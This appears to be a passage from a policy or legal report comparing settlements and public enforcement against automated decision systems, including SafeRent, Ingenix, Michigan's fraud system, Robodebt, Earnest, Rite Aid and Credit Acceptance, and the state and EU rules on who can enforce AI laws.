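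| | SafeRent | Ingenix | Michigan | Robodebt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filing to final approval | 2022–2024 | 2000–2010 | 2015–2024 | 2019–2026, over two settlements |
| Total payment | $2.275 million | $350 million | $20 million | A$587 million, besides refunds |
| Rough payment per person | $240–$320 if everyone eligible claimed | $1,000–$1,500 for a typical doctor | $6,200 per claimant, before fees | A$3,200 from the second settlement |
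| Payment compared with harm | No public estimate of the harm | About as large as the estimated underpayment | More than the claimants' losses, but few could claim | Extra compensation after refunds |
| Change in practice | No scores for voucher holders for five years | An independent database for five years | Automatic fraud findings had already ended | Debts based only on averaging had already ended |
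| Who checks | The renters' lawyers and the court | New York's attorney general | The agency itself | A royal commission, afterwards |
| Did it return? | No report of it; the term is still running | Yes, in a similar form | No report of it | No report of it |

### What SafeRent gave up

The renters settled with SafeRent before formal discovery began. Before settling, SafeRent showed the renters' lawyers confidential documents about how its scoring models work, according to the *Plaintiffs' Memorandum in Support of Their Unopposed Motion to Certify the Classes* (2024), filed by Cohen Milstein, one of the firms representing the renters. The two sides met with a mediator in November 2023 and signed an outline deal that December.

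SafeRent paid $1.175 million into a fund for renters. It also paid their lawyers $1.1 million, the full amount they had asked for, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Louis v. SafeRent Solutions, LLC*. The lawyers' share was 48% of the total, about three times the average that Fitzpatrick gives for class actions. That percentage doesn't account for the settlement's main benefit, which was a change in practice.

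SafeRent estimated that 3,300 to 4,200 people qualified. After the cost of notices and $10,000 for each of the two named plaintiffs, the fund would have paid them about $240 to $320 each if all of them had filed claims. Those who filed probably got more, because some people never do. A renter who had to take a flat costing $100 more a month would have lost $300 in three months.

The *Class Action Settlement Agreement and Release* (2024) bars SafeRent for five years from including its score, or a recommendation based on one, in reports from its "affordable" model, which many landlords use for applicants with vouchers. Landlords who use its other models get a score only if they certify that the applicant has no voucher. SafeRent can score voucher holders again if the National Fair Housing Alliance (a civil rights organisation) or another agreed body finds the score valid for them.

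SafeRent may still give landlords much of the same information, including the records behind the score and, if it names the source, another company's credit score, such as a FICO score. The renters had objected that credit history is a poor guide to whether a voucher holder will pay the rent. A landlord who rejects people over a low FICO score could therefore repeat the problem without using SafeRent's formula. No published figures show whether voucher holders now find homes more easily.

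A landlord who certified falsely would also be hard to catch, because SafeRent doesn't record who has a voucher and the agreement doesn't require it to investigate. The section on practice changes doesn't provide for an outside auditor. SafeRent certifies to the renters' lawyers that it has made the changes. The U.S. District Court for the District of Massachusetts' *Final Approval Order* (2024) allows the court to enforce them for five years after that certification.

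The lawsuit covered only Massachusetts, but The Verge's *AI Landlord Screening Tool Will Stop Scoring Low-Income Tenants After Discrimination Suit* (2024) reported that the practice changes apply nationwide. There is less evidence that the settlement affected the rest of the industry. Cohen Milstein's *Louis, et al. v. SafeRent Solutions, et al* calls the terms a baseline that other screening companies "should be following". A year after the settlement, the National Consumer Law Center (2025), which also represented the renters, was still asking states to ban automatic denials because landlords were rejecting people solely on a screening score.

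### Ingenix and what replaced it

When patients see a doctor outside their insurer's network, the insurer often pays a percentage of the "usual and customary" charge. Suppose that charge is $200 and the insurer covers 80%. It pays $160 and the patient pays $40. If a database puts the usual charge 28% too low, at $144, the insurer pays about $115 and the patient can owe $85.

New York's attorney general found understatements of up to 28% in some cases, worth hundreds of millions of dollars over ten years, according to KFF Health News' *UnitedHealth Agrees To Pay $350M To Settle Class-Action Lawsuits*. The $350 million settlement was therefore roughly as large as the estimated harm, which is unusual. UnitedHealth still gained from the delay, because at 5% interest each dollar it kept in 2000 would have grown to about $1.55 by the settlement in January 2009.

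The first cheques were due in February 2012, 12 years after the American Medical Association sued. In *United database settlement checks almost in the mail*, Berry (2012) reported that doctors would get about $200 million, patients about $50 million and lawyers $87.5 million in fees. Notices and claims processing took another $22 million. The AASM, a professional body for sleep medicine, passed on to its members an estimate that a typical doctor might receive $1,000 to $1,500.

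UnitedHealth also agreed to close the databases and spend $50 million on an independent replacement, as MPR News' *UnitedHealth settlement could affect insurance costs nationwide* (2009) reported. Other large insurers agreed to use the replacement too, but The New York Times' *Insurers reap hidden fees by slashing payments. You may get the bill* (2024) found that the agreements required its use for only five years.

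Many insurers now use MultiPlan, a data company that recommends how much to pay for out-of-network care. MultiPlan and the insurers often charge employers a percentage of the difference between the doctor's bill and the payment, so they earn more when the doctor is paid less. UnitedHealthcare has taken in about $1 billion a year from such programmes, enough to cover the cost of the whole 2009 settlement in a little over four months.

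Those fees aren't necessarily improper. Insurers say they need MultiPlan to resist overcharging, and Cigna cited bills of up to 19 times what the same providers charge Medicare. Unlike Ingenix, MultiPlan isn't an insurer's subsidiary. But patients can end up with the same problem. After Gail Lawson had surgery to repair a wound, UnitedHealthcare paid her doctor $5,449, leaving her with a bill of more than $100,000.

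The Capitol Forum's *MultiPlan's Independent Prices Can Be Set by Insurers, Sources Allege* attributes MultiPlan's rise directly to the end of the New York agreements. Romero (2026), in *New lawsuit accuses MultiPlan, insurers of out-of-network pricing "cartel"*, reports that a July 2026 antitrust suit accused MultiPlan and about two dozen insurers and plan administrators of holding down payments together. *Arizona v. MultiPlan Complaint* (State of Arizona, 2026) alleges that insurers supply the data for MultiPlan's algorithms. The doctors who sued over Ingenix made a similar allegation about its databases.

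### What two governments paid

Michigan's system made automatic fraud findings from October 2013 to August 2015, according to the State of Michigan's *Wrongful unemployment class action settlement deadlines approach in early April* (2023). The agency then seized wages and tax refunds. It later reviewed about 22,000 findings that the computer had made alone, and 93% were wrong.

The class members' lawyer told Bridge Michigan, in *Michigan judge approves $20 million settlement for jobless claimants falsely accused*, that they would all recover more than 100% of their losses. But very few of the people affected were in a position to claim. The agency first estimated that there were more than 40,000, according to MIRS's *Judge Gives Final OK To UIA Fraud Lawsuit Settlement*. The state's Supreme Court then excluded anyone whose first loss came before March 9, 2015, because they had missed a six-month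 deadline. That left 8,205 people, of whom 3,206 filed claims, or at most about 8% of the original estimate. (Some of the others got their money back another way, because the agency had refunded about $21 million by 2017.)

Australia's Robodebt scheme spread a person's yearly income evenly over 26 fortnights. A student who earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year, then lost her job and claimed benefits, would appear to have earned A$1,000 every fortnight, even when she had no work. The government would then demand money back.

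The government settled the class action for A$112 million, and a court approved the deal in 2021. SBS reported that a royal commission later uncovered information the first settlement hadn't taken into account. According to Information Age, the claimants' lawyers appealed, and the government chose not to defend the appeal. It agreed to pay another A$475 million, more than four times the original sum. The court approved the new settlement on 23 June 2026, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*.

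The New Daily's *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* (2026) reported about 125,000 registered claimants. A notice from the Federal Court of Australia (2025) proposed setting aside A$403.55 million for them, or about A$3,200 each. The New Daily puts the scheme's total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion, most of it refunds and cancelled debts.

The second settlement suggests that a case can settle for far too little when the facts come out only afterwards. SafeRent also settled without formal discovery, but a royal commission is unlikely to examine its score. Politics may also have raised the Australian payment. In *Robodebt Class Action Appeal Settlement*, Rowland, the attorney-general who announced it, blamed the previous government's "heartless and disastrous policies". Company directors settling a claim can rarely blame a political rival for the mistakes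 behind it.

### Lawsuits, regulators or publicity

Michigan's automatic fraud findings stopped in August 2015 and the plaintiffs filed their class action that September, so the class action can't have ended the findings. Press coverage and a separate federal lawsuit, *Zynda v. Arwood*, which began that April, may have contributed. The class action could still have influenced later reforms. In the State of Michigan's *Class action settlement approved by Court of Claims* (2024), the agency's director said that it "pointed out the limitations of our existing computer system".

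Australia stopped raising debts on averaged income alone in November 2019, a day before lawyers filed the class action. An individual test case, which Deanna Amato brought with the help of a legal aid organisation, better explains the change. The government conceded that her debt was unlawful, which made it hard to keep defending the same calculation against everyone else. The class action may have added pressure, since lawyers had announced it two months earlier. Individual test cases may work less well against firms, because a company that loses to one customer has more freedom to pay her and keep its formula.

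The Ingenix class action had run for almost nine years without closing the databases when UnitedHealth reached an agreement with New York's attorney general on January 13, 2009. The attorney general had opened an industry-wide investigation after complaints from patients such as Mary Jerome, who had ovarian cancer. UnitedHealth Group (2009) announced the replacement database as part of that agreement. The company settled the class action two days later. The attorney general probably caused the change in practice, though most of the money came from the class action.

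The SafeRent case is the best of the four examples for supporters of class actions. The Justice Department and the federal housing department filed a brief supporting the renters' reading of the law, but neither had ordered SafeRent to change anything. Publicity hadn't led the company to drop the score in the 17 months between the complaint and the mediation. SafeRent settled after a judge refused to dismiss the housing claims and it faced the cost of discovery.

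### Studies of employers after a lawsuit

The studies Fitzpatrick collected mostly measure prices and what companies tell investors. Research on job discrimination is more relevant to the hiring software cases, but its results are mixed.

Michael Selmi (2003), in *The Price of Discrimination*, found that employment discrimination class actions between 1991 and 2001 generally had little effect on firms' share prices. He also studied Texaco, Home Depot and Denny's after large settlements and concluded that such settlements often produce little real change. Sheryl Skaggs (2008), however, found from supermarkets' staffing records in *Producing Change or Bagging Opportunity?* that discrimination suits led to more women in management.

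In *Enforcement of Civil Rights Law in Private Workplaces*, Alexandra Kalev and Frank Dobbin (2006) compared lawsuits with government compliance reviews, using staffing data from private workplaces between 1971 and 2002. Reviews, in which officials examined how an employer hired and promoted people, had stronger and more lasting effects than lawsuits on the share of women and minorities in management.

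None of these studies is a controlled experiment. Lawyers choose whom to sue, and a company that is sued may already be under other pressure to change. The studies also concern managers' decisions, which a company has to change one workplace at a time, while a software vendor can correct a score, or undo the correction, for every customer overnight.

### Passing the cost to someone else

An indemnity is a contract term under which one company covers another's losses, and a firm can use one to make its vendor or customer pay for a lawsuit. An employer might ask its hiring software vendor for an indemnity, and the vendor might agree but cap it at one year's fees. If those fees are $200,000 and the employer settles for $5 million, the indemnity covers 4% of the settlement.

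A full indemnity would protect the employer better but give it less reason to check how its staff use the scores. If the employer indemnified the vendor instead, the vendor would have less reason to test its model. Courts sometimes refuse to enforce such arrangements. In *Equal Rights Center v. Niles Bolton Associates* (2010), a federal appeals court stopped an apartment developer from recovering the whole cost of its Fair Housing Act violations from its architect, because this would weaken the developer's incentive to obey the law. A court could reject a landlord's full indemnity from a score vendor for the same reason.

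Liability insurance spreads the cost more widely. An employer with a $1 million deductible and $10 million of cover pays only $1 million of a $5 million settlement. Insurers could restore some of the employer's lost incentive to take care by charging careless firms more or requiring tests. But when Tom Baker and Sean Griffith interviewed people in the directors' liability insurance market for *Ensuring Corporate Misconduct* (2010), they found that insurers did little to monitor the companies they covered. Policies often don't pay the cost of complying with an injunction, so changing a product can cost an insured firm more than a larger cash settlement would.

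Some insurers are now trying to avoid these risks. In January 2026 Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI, which produces text or images. These exclusions probably wouldn't apply to a forecast like nH Predict's or to State Farm's haggling deduction. The insurer W. R. Berkley has drafted a much broader exclusion that covers almost any use of AI, including systems that make predictions or recommendations.

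A broad insurance exclusion for AI would give both sides of a lawsuit a reason to avoid the term. Cigna says that PxDx uses neither AI nor an algorithm, and a company with such a policy would want to tell its insurer the same about its own system. The plaintiffs' lawyers might go along with this, because they would rather collect from an insurer than from a small vendor with no money. If the exclusion applied, a large company would bear the full cost and have more reason to be careful, but a small one might go bankrupt and leave its victims with nothing.

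### Withdrawing or renaming a tool

A company can also withdraw its software during a lawsuit and argue that the court has nothing left to prohibit. Judges usually reject this argument unless the company shows that it won't bring the software back. The company can still be liable for past losses, so withdrawal mainly limits future damages.

A new name does little by itself, and companies often have ordinary reasons for choosing one. SafeRent used to be called CoreLogic Rental Property Solutions, and MultiPlan became Claritev in 2025. Renaming matters more if a settlement covers only a named product. SafeRent's agreement therefore also covers any comparable model the company creates later, as well as tenant scores from other companies. When the agreement ends, by about the end of March 2030, SafeRent will be free to score voucher holders again without anyone validating the score, although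 housing discrimination laws will still apply.

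## Suits by attorneys general, agencies and consumer organisations

When SafeRent's agreement ends in 2030, the renters who sued will no longer be able to enforce its terms. A state attorney general could sue the company under housing discrimination law without waiting for another renter to bring a case. Public authorities have several advantages over private plaintiffs in cases about software, and one of their settlements restricts a scoring system much more closely than SafeRent's does. But they have brought few cases about automated decisions, and since April 2025 the federal government has been abandoning the legal theory best suited to them.

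### Suing without a class

Seventeen judges spent years deciding whether Clippinger could represent State Farm's other customers. An attorney general challenging a similar formula could avoid that question, because she would be enforcing the law in her own name. She would still have to prove that the formula was unfair or deceptive, and to get refunds she might have to show what customers had lost.

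Customers' arbitration clauses wouldn't bind an attorney general. In *EEOC v. Waffle House* (2002), a cook had agreed to arbitrate any dispute with his employer, but the Supreme Court let the EEOC sue over his dismissal and seek money for him because the agency itself had never agreed to arbitrate.

A public authority's most useful advantage in a software case is probably its power to demand documents before suing. UnitedHealth's customers sued in November 2023 and did not get a broad order for internal documents until March 2026. Massachusetts investigators examined the student lender Earnest's internal messages without filing a lawsuit. A public authority can also seek penalties that don't depend on anyone's loss, and it can negotiate changes to the system without finding a plaintiff who is likely to face the same software again.

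### A lender that didn't test its models

Earnest settled with the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office in July 2025 through an *Assurance of Discontinuance*, a settlement that took the place of a lawsuit. The document contains the office's allegations, which Earnest denied and no court ruled on.

Earnest's staff chose the factors and weights for its first student loan refinancing model, a scorecard. One factor was the "cohort default rate", the average rate at which a college's former students default on their loans. Two applicants with the same income and debts could get different scores because former students of their colleges had defaulted at different rates. The attorney general alleged that this penalised Black and Hispanic applicants more often than white ones. Earnest also automatically rejected anyone without at least a green card, before considering whether they could repay.

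Staff also allegedly sent rejected applicants the wrong reasons, because the drop-down menu staff had to choose from left out some of the educational factors in the model.

The Massachusetts attorney general also treated Earnest's failure to test its models for unequal effects as an unfair practice in itself. Not testing can help a firm in a private discrimination suit, but if courts accepted the attorney general's theory, firms would lose much of that advantage.

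Earnest paid $2.5 million and agreed to:

- keep the cohort default rate and school rankings out of its models
- drop the automatic rejection of people without green cards
- test its models every year, and again after events such as an update
- record each application's inputs, the model's prediction, how staff used it and whether the borrower later defaulted, and keep records of its decisions for four years
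- check that every reason in a rejection notice is accurate
- report to the attorney general for several years, and hand over raw data on Massachusetts customers when she asks for it

SafeRent's renters got no comparable access. But Earnest had already stopped using the cohort default rate in September 2017 and the green card rule in June 2023, so the settlement mainly added the testing, records and supervision. The money went to the state, and the attorney general may pass some of it on to borrowers but does not have to.

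### Accuracy claims and false matches

Texas settled in September 2024 with Pieces Technologies, whose software summarises hospital patients' records. Pieces had claimed a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one per 100,000, according to Healthcare IT News' *Texas AG settles with clinical genAI company*. Texas called the company's accuracy figures "likely inaccurate". The software doesn't make decisions about patients, so the case is at the edge of this subject, but the same theory would apply to any vendor that advertises an error rate.

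That figure is hard to support. If it means one severe error per 100,000 summaries, someone would have to check about 300,000 summaries and find no severe errors to be 95% confident of it. For five years, Pieces must either explain what the figure means and how it was calculated, or hire an independent auditor. Pieces paid nothing and denied wrongdoing. It also complained that the state's press release misrepresented the settlement. Alder reports the company saying that the settlement "makes no mention of the safety of Pieces products". Texas didn't need an injured patient to bring the case, but a class action would have struggled without one.

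In 2023, the FTC brought a case against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid over its use of facial recognition to spot suspected shoplifters in hundreds of stores from 2012 to 2020. The FTC alleged that the system produced thousands of false matches, more often in stores in mostly Black and Asian areas, and that employees followed, searched or publicly accused innocent customers. Rite Aid allegedly didn't test the system's accuracy or ask its vendors whether they had.

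Even a fairly accurate system can produce mostly false alerts. Suppose that 100,000 people enter the stores and ten of them are on the watch list. If the software recognises all ten but wrongly flags one in 1,000 of the others, it produces about 100 false alerts and ten correct ones, so roughly ten alerts in eleven are wrong.

The order banned Rite Aid from using facial recognition for surveillance for five years. It also required the company to delete the images and any algorithms developed from them, a stronger remedy than any in the private cases because a firm can't quietly resume using a deleted model. But the order had little practical effect on Rite Aid. The company said it had stopped using the software more than three years earlier, according to Biometric Update's *Rite Aid’s proposed biometrics ban would sideline it for 5 years*. It was also already bankrupt, and it closed its last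 stores in October 2025. Any deterrent effect would have to be on other retailers.

### Credit Acceptance and its own predictions

The largest recent action involves Credit Acceptance, which finances used cars for people with poor credit and scores each loan by the percentage it expects to collect. The scores may have been accurate, but *Attorney General Raoul Announces $694 Million Multistate Settlement with Subprime Auto Lender* (Illinois Attorney General's Office, 2026) describes the states' allegation that the company sometimes made loans even when it predicted it wouldn't recover the principal.

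In an invented example, a borrower owes $12,000 plus $6,000 in interest, and the score is 60%, so the lender expects to collect $10,800, less than the principal. The lender can still profit if it paid the car dealer only $8,000 for the loan, but the borrower will probably default and may lose the car. The states could use the score against the lender as evidence of what it knew, whereas plaintiffs in most of the other cases want to show that a prediction was wrong.

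Forty states and Washington, D.C. announced the settlement in September 2026. It provides $60 million in cash for borrowers, $634 million in debt relief and $15 million for the states. It requires the company to warn borrowers about risky loans and resolves claims that dealers slipped unwanted insurance and service contracts into the deals.

The debt relief costs the company less than its face value. Of the $634 million, $388 million is for people whose cars it had already repossessed. If it expected to collect ten cents on the dollar from them, cancelling those debts would cost it about $39 million. Borrowers still benefit, because nobody can pursue them for the debt.

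The case was also slow. According to Auto Remarketing's *Credit Acceptance responds to suit by CFPB & NY AG*, the investigation began in May 2019. New York and the federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau sued together in January 2023. The settlement covers risky loans made as late as November 2025, which suggests that the company was still making them after almost three years of litigation.

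The bureau dropped out of the suit in 2025 (Hill, 2026, *Auto Lender, NY Near Deal To End 'Predatory' Loan Suit*), but New York continued the case. It would probably have ended then if the bureau had been the only plaintiff.

### The federal retreat from disparate impact

On April 23, 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which directed federal agencies to stop using disparate impact as far as the law allows. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) describes the order as instructing the EEOC and the Justice Department to eliminate the theory from civil rights enforcement. The EEOC told its staff to close pending complaints that rested only on disparate impact by the end of September 2025. The consumer bureau's new lending rule also moves away from disparate impact, as does the EEOC's plan to withdraw the 1978 guidelines.

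The order ended few cases about AI. Even before it, the EEOC had never sued an employer over the use of AI, according to Seyfarth Shaw's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026). It had sued over simpler software. In 2022 it accused the tutoring company iTutorGroup of programming its application system to reject women aged 55 or over and men aged 60 or over, and the company paid $365,000 to settle. The alleged discrimination was intentional, so the agency could bring the same case today. It is much less likely to bring a case like Mobley's, which doesn't require proof that anyone intended the result.

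Private plaintiffs can no longer count on help like the EEOC's brief for Mobley. The agency has said that the age discrimination law protects job applicants, a view Judge Lin found persuasive. If the agency drops that view too, Workday will have a better argument before the Ninth Circuit.

Employers also no longer face a form of supervision that seems to have worked. Kalev and Dobbin found that government compliance reviews did more than lawsuits to bring women and minorities into management. Those reviews covered federal contractors under a 1965 presidential order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025.

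The president can't repeal a statute, however, and Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII in 1991, so private plaintiffs can still use it. States can also enforce their own versions. FBT Gibbons' *Disparate Impact Discrimination in AI Underwriting Alleged Against Student Loan Company* places the Earnest settlement among several state actions that followed the federal cutbacks.

### Who can enforce the state laws

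Legislatures have mostly kept private plaintiffs away from new duties that are specific to AI, while leaving older discrimination laws open to them.

| Rule | Main duty | In force | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado SB 26-189 | Notice, explanation, correction, human review | January 2027 | Attorney general only |
| Connecticut SB 5 | Notice to workers and job applicants | October 2027 for notices | Attorney general only |
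| Texas AI law | No intentional discrimination | January 2026 | Attorney general only |
| Illinois HB 3773 | No discriminatory effect; notice | January 2026 | The state, and individuals who first complain to its civil rights agency |
| California employment rules | No discrimination through automated systems; records | October 2025 | The state, and individuals who first complain to its civil rights agency |
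| New York City hiring law | Yearly bias audit and notice | 2023 | The city |

A federal court blocked enforcement of Colorado's 2024 law on April 27, 2026 (Scace, 2026, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*), and in May the state replaced it with a narrower one, *Senate Bill 26-189* (Colorado General Assembly). The 2024 law would have required firms to take steps against algorithmic discrimination, while the new law mainly requires them to tell people about the software.

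From January 2027, a firm that rejects someone with the help of such a system will have 30 days to explain the system's role. The person can then ask for the system's name, its developer and the kinds of data it used. They can have wrong facts corrected, but not the score itself. They can also ask for a review by someone who has the authority to overrule the system and doesn't simply defer to it, but the firm only has to offer this where it is "commercially reasonable".

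Penalties run up to $20,000 per violation, according to the National Law Review, so 1,000 missing notices could in theory cost a firm $20 million. But until 2030 the attorney general must usually give a firm 60 days to fix a violation before suing. A firm that hasn't knowingly or repeatedly broken the law therefore has little reason to worry about being caught the first time, because it can comply after receiving the attorney general's letter.

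Few people may be available to send the letters. The legislature gave the attorney general's department $46,190 for the law, on the assumption that it would need 0.4 of a full-time post. One person working those hours would need about seven years to read Cigna's 2.1 million pages at ten seconds a page. (The department has other staff, but they have other work.)

The act would also do little for people like UnitedHealth's patients, because it exempts most decisions by health insurers and requires only a general notice from them. Other insurers count as compliant if they are subject to Colorado's separate law on insurance algorithms.

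Since October 2026, employers in Connecticut have been unable to defend against a discrimination claim by saying that software made the decision. Rejected applicants can use that rule in their own suits because, as Ogletree Deakins points out, the state's existing employment discrimination law lets individuals sue. Only the notice duties are enforceable exclusively by the attorney general. The same act sets up a technology fellowship in the attorney general's office but provides no new money for it, according to the Connecticut Office of Legislative Research's *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (2026).

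New York City relies on one office to enforce its hiring law. A state audit in December 2025 called the city's enforcement "ineffective", citing misdirected complaints and superficial reviews of employers' published audits (Mills, 2026, *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*).

The federal government has also tried to limit state laws. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge them in court, and the order criticised Colorado's 2024 law by name. Displacing a state statute takes a federal law, or a court ruling that the statute conflicts with one, so an executive order can't do it alone. Mills reported in late November 2026 that there was still no federal law on AI in hiring, so the state rules in the table stand unless a court blocks them.

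### Consumer organisations in Europe

The European Union lets approved non-profit organisations bring some of these suits. Under its Representative Actions Directive, which has applied since June 2023, each member state approves bodies that can sue a company for breaking any of a long list of EU consumer and data protection laws. An organisation that seeks only an injunction doesn't have to show that anyone lost money or that the company was careless. If it seeks compensation, national law decides whether consumers must opt in.

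Article 80 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) also lets a person authorise a non-profit to bring her data protection claim. Member states may let such bodies act without anyone's authorisation, but not to seek compensation. This route is important for workers, because the directive protects people only as consumers. The GDPR also restricts decisions that software makes alone, so a claim under it can challenge the automation itself.

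In the best-known European cases, organisations sued without using either collective route. In 2019 three Italian unions sued Deliveroo in Bologna under discrimination law. The company ranked its riders for first choice of shifts and marked them down for cancelling late, whatever the reason. In December 2020 the court found that this discriminated against riders who went on strike, since it treated a strike like any other absence. It awarded the unions €50,000, although Deliveroo had already dropped the system. The unions didn't need a named rider or the source code, because the flaw was visible in the rule.

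In 2023 an Amsterdam appeals court ruled for several drivers whose accounts Uber had closed for alleged fraud. Worker Info Exchange, a non-profit that helps workers get their data, supported the case. The court found that human involvement in some of the decisions was little more than symbolic and ordered Uber to explain them. Judge Drozd said something similar about Cigna's doctors, but he was interpreting a promise in a health plan, while the Dutch court applied a law that protects everyone. In November 2025 Worker Info Exchange threatened Uber with a collective action over the software that sets drivers' pay.

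Money is the main limit on these organisations. The loser normally pays the winner's legal costs, and an injunction brings in no money to cover them. Outside investors can fund a compensation claim where national law allows it, but they may not steer the case, and Germany bars the suit if the funder has been promised more than 10% of the proceeds. If an insurer's formula underpaid 10,000 Germans by €200 each, the claim would be worth €2 million and a funder could receive at most €200,000. If the case would cost €500,000 to bring, no investor would fund it. In the United States, a lawyer would file the case for a quarter or a third of the recovery, though customers may resent that share.

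### Whether public suits can replace private ones

The record on automated decisions gives little support to the old idea that government suits could take over small claims. Private lawyers brought the cases against UnitedHealth, Humana, Cigna, Workday and Eightfold. Public authorities have better legal tools, but they choose only a few targets from everything that companies do, and their attention is moving away from automated decisions. One of their clearest priorities is AI that poses as a doctor, lawyer or other licensed professional, according to an analysis summarised in PYMNTS's *State AGs Expand AI Enforcement Using Traditional Consumer Protection Laws* (2026). California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November 2026 over the safety of its testing of advanced models.

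Supporters of both kinds of suit say that each helps the other, and there is better evidence for this. Judge Elkins cited a Senate investigation when she widened discovery against UnitedHealth. The notices that Colorado will require could tell rejected applicants which company scored them, which is more than Mobley or Cigna's customers knew at the start. Colorado's act also confirms that a vendor can be liable under the state's discrimination laws when customers use its system as intended, and it voids contracts that make one company pay for the other's discrimination. Private plaintiffs can't enforce the notice rules themselves, but these provisions still help them.

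A public settlement may still come too late to help the people affected. Earnest's settlement with Massachusetts doesn't stop borrowers from suing, and it identifies the factor used, the dates and the groups that factor allegedly harmed. But federal lending law gives applicants five years to sue, and Earnest stopped using the cohort default rate almost eight years before the settlement. Applicants excluded by the green card rule in its last two years still had time to sue. They would need to get Earnest's files themselves, because the attorney general agreed to keep the company's confidential information secret.
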